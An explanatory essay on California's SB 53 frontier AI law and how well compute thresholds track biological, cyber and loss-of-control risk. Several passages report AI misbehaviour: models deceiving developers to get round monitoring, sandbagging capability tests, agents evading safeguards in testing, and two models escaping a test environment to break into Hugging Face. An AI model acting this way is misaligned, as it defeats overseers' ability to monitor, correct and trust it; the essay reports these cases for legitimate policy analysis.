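After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on how California should govern advanced AI. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Wiener put many of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

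SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its duty to take reasonable care. Instead, it mostly requires developers to explain what they are doing about the risk.

### What the working group advised

The group considered thresholds based on the company, the cost of building a model, the model's abilities, or its effects on the public. It treated training compute as a measure of cost.

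The group cautioned against general company-level tests, such as staff numbers or revenue. Small firms can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. A revenue test might cover a huge firm in another industry that was only trying out AI.

It also advised against using training compute alone. The amount of compute needed varies greatly with the kind of data a model handles, and it does not measure how many people use the model. Developers had also begun to get better results by running a finished model for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. The group concluded that training compute might work best as an initial filter, since it takes little effort to apply. It preferred compute to other measures of cost because money spent and the size of the training data are harder to compare between developers.

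Test results and downstream effects relate more directly to the aims of safety policy, and the group called them promising. But there was no agreement on which tests to trust, and a company that publishes its model openly may not know who uses it.

The group also found that evidence of the dangers had grown, even since its March 2025 draft. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Models from several companies showed signs of strategic deception and often detected when they were being tested. The group described these effects as benign so far but thought they might foreshadow future harm. California's legislators therefore had experimental evidence to cite, in addition to arguments, when they took up the risk of loss of control again in 2025.

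### Who has to comply

AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) or other material changes by the developer. The earlier example model, at 9 × 10^25 operations, falls below the threshold. If its developer added 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

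A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. The definition refers to compute the developer itself uses, so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's large model is probably not covered. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but SB 53 has none.

A *large frontier developer* and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding the test by training its models through a small subsidiary.

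| Subject | Duties based on compute alone | Further duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and follow it |
| Models in internal use | None | Send the state regular summaries of the risk |
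| Serious incidents | Report them to the state | None |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not silence or punish them | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Statements about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead | Do not mislead about following the framework either |

The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face a fine under this act, though an employee could sue it for retaliation.

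### How the revenue test got in

The 8 July 2025 version of the bill had no revenue test and used training compute to identify the companies it covered. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, its duties extended to all its foundation models. It could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it chose them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million, a figure the AI company Anthropic had recently suggested. The committee cited the working group's warning about relying on compute alone and wanted to avoid burdening start-ups.

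In early September, amendments raised the figure to $500 million and created the lower tier of duties. They also limited most of the law to models that are themselves above 10^26 operations, so compute now determines which models are covered as well as which companies.

The committee followed only half of the working group's advice. The group wanted a closer look at whatever passed the compute filter, but the committee added a second filter of a kind the group had advised against. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations pointed this out in a letter that quoted the group's passage on DeepSeek and asked for the bill to focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, reproduces the letter.

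That objection seems right to the extent that the threshold is meant to find dangerous models. A start-up can raise a lot of money before it has any revenue. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs 70 million dollars. At that price, a company with 300 million dollars from investors and no customers could train a frontier model without having to publish a risk assessment. The revenue test makes more sense as a way to match paperwork to a company's means.

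New York's RAISE Act also starts from 10^26 operations. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, added a test of $100 million in computing costs, much as SB 1047 had. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this version had no procedure like SB 53's for reviewing its definitions. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois legislators were considering similar rules on published safety protocols, with annual outside audits, according to the working group's report.

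### Why 10^26 again

In its July analysis, the committee did not explain the choice of 10^26. It noted only that the number was ten times the European one and matched SB 1047's. The legislators seem to have adopted an existing figure. The committee also described the number as a speed, in operations per second, which is a common mistake.

By then, though, a few models had probably crossed the threshold, so it identified the largest existing models rather than the next generation. This fits an aim stated in the law's findings, which is to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it.

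### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large harm in one of several ways. The September amendments changed how large the harm must be and which ways of causing it count.

| Part of the definition | Draft of July 2025 | Final law | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same | Misuse |
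| Cyber attacks | Carrying out an attack or assisting in one | Carrying out an attack with no meaningful human oversight | Misuse or loss of control |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Misuse or loss of control |
| Evasion | Evading the control of the developer or user | The same | Loss of control |
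| Size of harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Any |

The lower casualty figure widened the definition, but the new wording on cyber attacks narrowed it considerably. Suppose a gang uses a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid, directs the attack at every step and causes two billion dollars in damage. The July draft would have covered this as assistance, but the final law probably does not, because people supervised the model throughout. The final law would probably cover the damage if the gang had instead told an AI agent to attack the grid and left it unsupervised.

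This is surprising because the law's own findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave people precise instructions for a cyber attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the new wording among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, but gave no specific reason for it.

The final definition emphasizes loss of control more than SB 1047's did. It includes evasion of control, which was not in SB 1047's list of harms, and it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful supervision.

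Like SB 1047, the law leaves out risks from information that people can find elsewhere. This follows the working group's advice to consider *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what older technologies allow. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars.

### Models that never leave the company

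A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* on its website and review it at least once a year. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights from theft, and responds to incidents. The company must also explain the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company sets these thresholds itself, as under the European code of practice.

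The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must send a summary of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

These duties are the law's clearest sign of concern about loss of control. A terrorist cannot use a model that is available only to its developer's staff. An employee might misuse the model or a thief might copy it, though the framework deals with theft separately. Most of the remaining danger comes from the model itself, which might deceive the people testing it or interfere with the company's computers.

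The committee gave a similar reason, writing that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. It quoted the working group's warning that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour and get around their safeguards. Reports on released models would not reveal such behaviour in time.

The July draft would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use. The final law makes summaries of those assessments confidential and exempts them from California's public-records law. The trade associations still objected because they thought the quarterly summaries were unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

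### Reporting incidents

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
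- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only incident on this list that a company must report before anyone suffers harm. If a model secretly disabled its own monitoring, the developer might have to report that within 15 days, even if engineers noticed at once and repaired it. The developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the model's weights if nobody got hurt. The July draft treated any theft of weights as an incident, as SB 1047 had, but the September amendments required that the theft cause death or injury.

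The deception clause has an exception for tests designed to bring out deception. Without it, a company that tested its models for deception would have to report the tests that found it. The exception may be hard to apply when a model misbehaves during a test of something else, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The working group had recommended this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It had also advised starting with a narrow list of harms so that serious reports would not be lost among minor ones.

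### Protecting employees

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act.

The law's whistleblower protection covers foundation models of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. A safety researcher at such a company could report a dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations, although the company would not have to publish anything about it. Workers at a company that trains only small models do not get this protection.

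The trade associations argued that California's existing whistleblower laws were enough and that people would disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. The working group answered that many existing laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, while a company can do something dangerous and against its own safety policy without breaking any law. The September amendments removed contractors from the new protection, so it does not cover an outside expert hired to red-team a company's model.

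### Why the law works mainly by disclosure

SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July the committee proposed that companies disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final text omits this proposal.

The main exception is that developers must follow their own frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and then releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to 1 million dollars. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Before the September amendments, the maximum penalty was 10 million dollars.

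A company could reduce its exposure by promising very little. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics and competitors could then see what it had dropped, and the law relies in large part on their being able to do so. The committee compared the reports with the history of the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

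Anthropic supported the bill and said it would make existing practice compulsory, since Anthropic and several competitors already published safety frameworks. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The legislature similarly found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that the public and government needed "timely and accurate information".

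The working group recommended independent assessment because disclosure is less useful if nobody can check it. The July amendments would have required annual audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement. A company now has to say how it uses outside assessors, though it can apparently say that it uses none.

The duties therefore fit a goal of transparency better than one of prevention, even though the definition of catastrophic risk names particular dangers. Developers must make some information public and report some only to the state.

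### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented this review as the way to keep the law responsive to new technology and international standards.

The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria come from the working group's report. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that this is consistent with the law's purposes. It could recommend replacing compute as the measure, an option the working group wanted to keep open, but only the legislature can change the law. An earlier version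 of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine covered developers by regulation.

The review is meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The European rule has a similar aim, while SB 1047's was to track how dangerous models were.

These aims can require opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose that in 2028 the largest models take 10^28 operations to train, and better algorithms let a model trained with 5 × 10^25 help someone make a biological weapon. Tracking danger would then mean lowering the threshold, but tracking the frontier would mean raising it. The committee wrote that the compute needed for a catastrophic model may decrease as training becomes more efficient, and gave this as a reason for flexibility. The statute's instructions don't really address that problem, but in its findings the legislature acknowledged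 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous, and said that another law may then be necessary.

### Compliance and the laws of 2026

The confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to judge how well companies complied with SB 53 in its first year. The public can check whether a company has published a framework and a report on each new model, but cannot see the incident reports or the summaries of internal use. The state's first anonymized summaries of incidents and employee reports are not due until 1 January 2027.

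On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that partly address the lack of independent checks. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems. An earlier version would have created a state commission to set standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The registry is due by January 2029, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

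SB 813 has no compute threshold or revenue test. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* applies to auditors of any AI system or model, including small ones. AB 1405 seems to have similar scope, since the March 2026 draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* defines AI in the same broad terms. Neither bill needs a compute threshold for the purpose SB 53 uses one, because both regulate auditors rather than the companies that train models.

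SB 813 explicitly makes it optional for developers to hire one of the approved organizations. A company may still want an audit for its own protection, because the audit can count as evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. MLex (2026) described the two laws as a first step towards compulsory audits. If California makes audits compulsory, it will have to decide which developers need them, and 10^26 operations would be one obvious threshold to start with.

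## How well training compute tracks each risk

SB 53 uses the same training-compute threshold for models that might help someone make a weapon and models that might deceive their developers. Training compute could track one of these risks well and the other poorly.

Ideally, researchers would train otherwise identical models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations and measure what each could do. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for the largest would cost $70 million. Researchers have mostly had to compare commercial models that also differ in many other ways, so the evidence is indirect.

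### Biological weapons

OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in 2025, but its training compute was probably well under the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which puts o3 below 6.3 × 10^25. The model was probably above the European threshold of 10^25. If officials meant the American threshold to mark the point where a chatbot knows a worrying amount about viruses, they set it too high.

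A good test score does not show that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested for such help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or ordinary internet access only. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Most of the few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

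Of the people with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could also have missed a real benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a nine-point fall in the completion rate to a six-point rise, which would nearly double it. The results also don't show how much a model helps someone who already has some training, or how much newer models would help a novice.

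Hong and colleagues compared people who had a model's help with people who had none. They didn't compare large models with small ones, so their result is about the link between capability and risk. A model that beats experts on written tests may not yet make a beginner much more dangerous, because the beginner still has to do the physical work.

The general thresholds fail more clearly for specialised biological models. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so neither the European nor the Californian threshold would cover any known biology model, regardless of what it could design.

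Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that the models that passed it did not look clearly more dangerous than their predecessors, so the threshold may have been too low if it was meant to mark a jump in risk. She also notes that a user can paste a large amount of biological data into a general model's prompt. The model can then work with data it was not trained on, and neither its training compute nor the type of its training data reveals this.

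### Cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured the models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models that year could do tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they had begun to complete tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience.

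Training compute rose much less than hacking ability. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Better training methods, and more computation when the models were in use, presumably account for most of the improvement in hacking. A regulator who predicted hacking ability from training compute would have expected far less progress.

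The ability also spreads quickly. In mid-2026 AISI compared the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the top closed models released four months earlier. On one of AISI's simulated company networks, which takes 32 steps to break into fully, or about 20 hours for a human expert, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

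AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about 85 dollars with the closed models and an estimated 46 dollars with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task.

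The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because there are fewer of them. The gap may also have widened since. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

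AISI does not report how much compute went into these models, so its results cannot show whether the open ones needed less. They do show how little time a threshold can give governments. Even if a government set the threshold at exactly the right level to cover the first model that could break into a company network, somebody might publish a similar open model within six months, and nobody could recall it.

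Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that models small enough to run on a personal computer tend to match the abilities of frontier models in less than a year. Such a model might have 30 billion parameters and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute is 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold. A law aimed at misuse would have to cover models like this one, but all the general thresholds exclude it.

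### Loss of control

A model can escape its developers' oversight only if it can carry out long tasks without help. According to AISI, models now complete more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. Larger training runs probably contributed to this improvement, but the modest growth in compute suggests that they were not the main cause.

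For this risk to occur, the model must also behave in ways its developers do not want, and compute is a much worse guide to that. Hooker points out that a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one has had training to make it safe. Her point applies to every risk, but most strongly to this one, because deception and unauthorised action depend so much on which behaviour the developer rewarded. A developer who rewards a model only for finishing tasks may teach it to get around obstacles, including rules. Changing the reward can fix or worsen this without changing the number of operations much.

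Training compute has an advantage for loss-of-control risk that it lacks for the other risks, because a deceptive model cannot change how many operations its developer used to train it. Such a model might do badly on a capability test on purpose, which Heim and Koessler list among the weaknesses of capability thresholds. Tests for dangerous abilities are therefore least trustworthy for exactly the models that a loss-of-control law is most meant to cover, so compute is useful as a backstop even though it is a crude measure.

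Training compute is also known early enough that a threshold based on it can require precautions before a model is tested. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The harm came from the company's own testing, so a duty that began at release would not have prevented it.

A training-compute threshold cannot ensure that precautions work, or that anyone finds out when they fail. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who negotiated the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of a break-in from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The EU's threshold identified which companies to watch, but officials still needed prompt incident reports.

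### Visibility

A government that only wants to know who is training the largest models needs a measure that picks out a manageable number of developers, and compute can do this even if it doesn't predict danger. For a while, the thresholds did this well.

Epoch AI's public list, which covers releases up to mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and 22 others that might have been. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) are above 10^26. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26.

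There is no comparable count for 2026, only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario, about 10 in its cautious one and about 80 in its aggressive one. The middle scenario reaches 235 by 2030. These figures exclude later versions built on the same base model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Both projections rely on a database of notable models, so the real totals are probably higher.

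An office that wanted to read carefully about five models would struggle to do the same for 200. The threshold would still cover the newest and largest models, but officials would have to find the reports on them among many about familiar ones.

Outsiders also have trouble knowing which models are above a threshold. Epoch AI has what it calls a high-precision estimate for only nine of its 33 models, and none of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24.

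The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold. But Epoch AI's later article on GPT-5 uses 200 million dollars as an illustrative cost for most of GPT-4.5's training. At Heim and Koessler's price, that would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times the threshold.

Estimates of training compute made from benchmark scores are also not evidence that compute predicts performance, because they are based on that assumption. Any fair test of the relationship must therefore exclude many of the best-known recent models.

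Regulators are better placed than outsiders to know a model's training compute because they can demand the figure. They could still use outside estimates as a rough check. With estimates accurate to within a factor of about two, they would probably catch a company that reported 10^25 operations for a run of 10^26, but not one that understated its total by 20 per cent to stay under the threshold.

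### Why less training compute now goes further

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If OpenAI had kept to that pattern, GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations to train, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

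Epoch AI attributes the change to better training after pre-training, the long first run. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Around September 2024, they learned to train models to reason through problems, largely by reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million afterwards.

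Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction in pre-training compute a rough estimate, and the figure varies between tests. The reduction may also happen only once. Developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of total compute, and further gains would then require larger runs again. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, a single tenfold reduction is as large as the difference between the European and American thresholds.

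Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes training data for a smaller "student". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still use fewer than 10^25 operations. Take the earlier example model, with 500 billion parameters, as the teacher, and give it a student with 50 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes

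6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations,

which is well below the European threshold. If the teacher wrote all of those tokens, however, writing them took about 2N operations each, or 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 in total. The European Commission's rules count the generation of private synthetic data, so the student's total would be 1.3 × 10^25 and it would be over the line. With only a tenth as much teacher-written data, the total would be 4 × 10^24 and the student would be under it again. In neither case would the count include the 9 × 10^25 operations that produced the teacher, although the student owes much of its ability to them.

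Some of the improvement comes after training, when a user can have a model reason at length, look things up, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In use, the example model needs about 10^12 operations per token. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 10^19 operations, roughly a nine-millionth of its training compute. Those attempts could let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail, but their compute does not count towards any of the thresholds. Hooker cites an estimate that these and other improvements made after the main training run are worth as much as multiplying training compute by five to 20.

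Fine-tuning is cheap enough that someone could also use it to remove a model's safeguards and barely change the total.

### Which way the number should move

Even without these shortcuts, researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls every year. The rate is uncertain. Suppose first that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need

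10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24

in October 2026. If the yearly gain is sixfold, the figure is 10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 4.6 × 10^23.

A threshold meant to track a fixed danger should therefore fall over time. If the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold each year, and 10^26 was the right threshold in 2023 for catching models that could help with a pathogen, then by 2026 a law would need a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 or lower to catch the same ability. By the same reasoning, California effectively raised the federal threshold when it wrote 10^26 into SB 53 two years after the order. The equivalent number in 2025 would have been about 1.1 × 10^25, close to the European threshold.

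A threshold meant to keep track of the leading developers should rise as their models use more training compute. The order's threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the best-known large model of its time. Five times Grok 4's training compute would be 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

| Purpose of the threshold | Assumption | Equivalent in October 2026 of 10^26 in October 2023 |
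|---|---|---|
| Catch a fixed level of ability | Methods improve sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Catch a fixed level of ability | Methods improve threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Stay just above the largest runs | Based on Grok 4, the largest known run | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Stay just above the largest runs | Compute grows fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^28 |

The threshold for catching the original danger and the threshold for singling out the frontier started at the same number, but after three years they need to be at least 600 times apart. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long. If 10^26 is left unchanged, it becomes too high to catch the original danger and too low to single out the frontier.

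Lowering a compute threshold to track a fixed level of danger gradually removes one of its main advantages, which is that it exempts small developers automatically. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations costs about $2.6 million, and a run of 4.6 × 10^23 costs about $320,000. Some universities and many start-ups could afford that. By May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations.

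Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society can prepare for a danger, for example by repairing software flaws, so that the same ability does less harm later. Experience may also show that models above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips bring more companies over the threshold without changing what a given number of operations can produce, so a government that raises the threshold for this reason reduces paperwork but accepts more risk.

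A law could avoid the drift by using *effective compute*, the number of operations a model would have needed to perform as well with the methods of some earlier date. Assuming the threefold rate, a model trained with 3.7 × 10^24 operations in October 2026 would have an effective compute of 10^26 in 2023 terms. But researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use for the conversion, and nobody can do it reliably until the model exists. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies but advise regulators against it for now.

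### Hooker's critique and the reply

In 2024, Hooker drew a harsher conclusion from much of this evidence, arguing that compute thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She reasoned that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

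Her main evidence was the improvement in small models. On one public leaderboard, the best average score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. These examples show more clearly that parameter count is a poor guide to performance than that compute is, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than a 100-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion.

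She also argues that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, but that these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Many products combine several models and outside tools, she adds, so a system may be dangerous even if none of its parts exceeds a threshold. In her view, a single threshold also unfairly penalizes multilingual models, since each extra language takes more compute.

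Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker points to real difficulties but misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds and describes the existing laws inaccurately. The laws mostly use the thresholds to decide which models need a closer look, and such a filter can flag some harmless models as long as the next stage identifies them. Her objections would be close to decisive against a law that imposed heavy restrictions on every model above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler add that improvements after pre-training are unlikely to make a model more capable than others trained with several orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of these techniques work better on large models.

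This reply answers the complaint about harmless large models better than the one about dangerous small ones, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the next stage unless the law has another way to bring it in, as the EU's does. The reply also relied on the relationship between compute and capability changing gradually. The saving in compute that Epoch AI describes came quickly, although it was about one order of magnitude rather than the several that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

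A more practical defence is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if they later spread to other models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument when GPT-4 was still a leading model, reasoning that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is only a partial counterexample, because it was still a very large model by most standards and probably above the European threshold. The argument supports watching large training runs for early signs of danger, but not assuming that every model below the threshold is safe.

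Some critics also argue that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute to avoid the rules (Hyperdimensional, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*). The incentive exists, but it is probably small compared with the money a company saves by training a model more cheaply.

Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, set at some percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. A percentile would solve the problem of too many reports. But it would always select some models, even in a year when all of them were harmless, and it would drop a dangerous model as soon as enough larger ones appeared. A percentile suits a law meant to monitor frontier models. Hooker also recommended that governments state which future risks justify the extra scrutiny. That is more useful for a law meant to prevent a particular harm, because without such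 a statement nobody can tell whether a given threshold is working.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another response to these problems is to apply the duties to companies. A law could require any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research in a year to manage the risks of everything it builds.

GPT-5 is a good argument for a company-level rule. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 spending went on experiments, according to Epoch AI. A run of 10^26 operations, costing $70 million, would be less than 1 per cent of the 2025 figure. A rule based only on the final run can therefore miss a company whose overall capabilities are growing. A company-level rule would also remove the need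 to decide which operations belong to which model, and it would cover a small student model and its teacher together.

The approach suits loss of control particularly well. If a model breaks out during a test, the outcome depends on how the company runs its tests, secures its computers and responds to warnings. These are habits of an organisation, and a company is not safe if it follows good ones for its largest model but not for a slightly smaller one.

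A spending test can miss models that criminals could misuse, because a small company can distil or fine-tune someone else's model and publish the result. California's working group cited DeepSeek as a reason not to rely on company size, and AISI's results on open-weight models strengthen that objection. The test could also burden a rich company that does a lot of harmless research, and a developer might try to avoid it by splitting its work between separate firms. What a fixed spending threshold covers would also change over time, since the same money buys more computing and better methods each year.

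A law could cover any developer with either a very large training run or very large research spending. This would include a well-funded start-up with one huge model as well as an established company whose best model is fairly small. California instead applies its stricter duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, which spares more companies but also lets a developer avoid those duties by failing either test.
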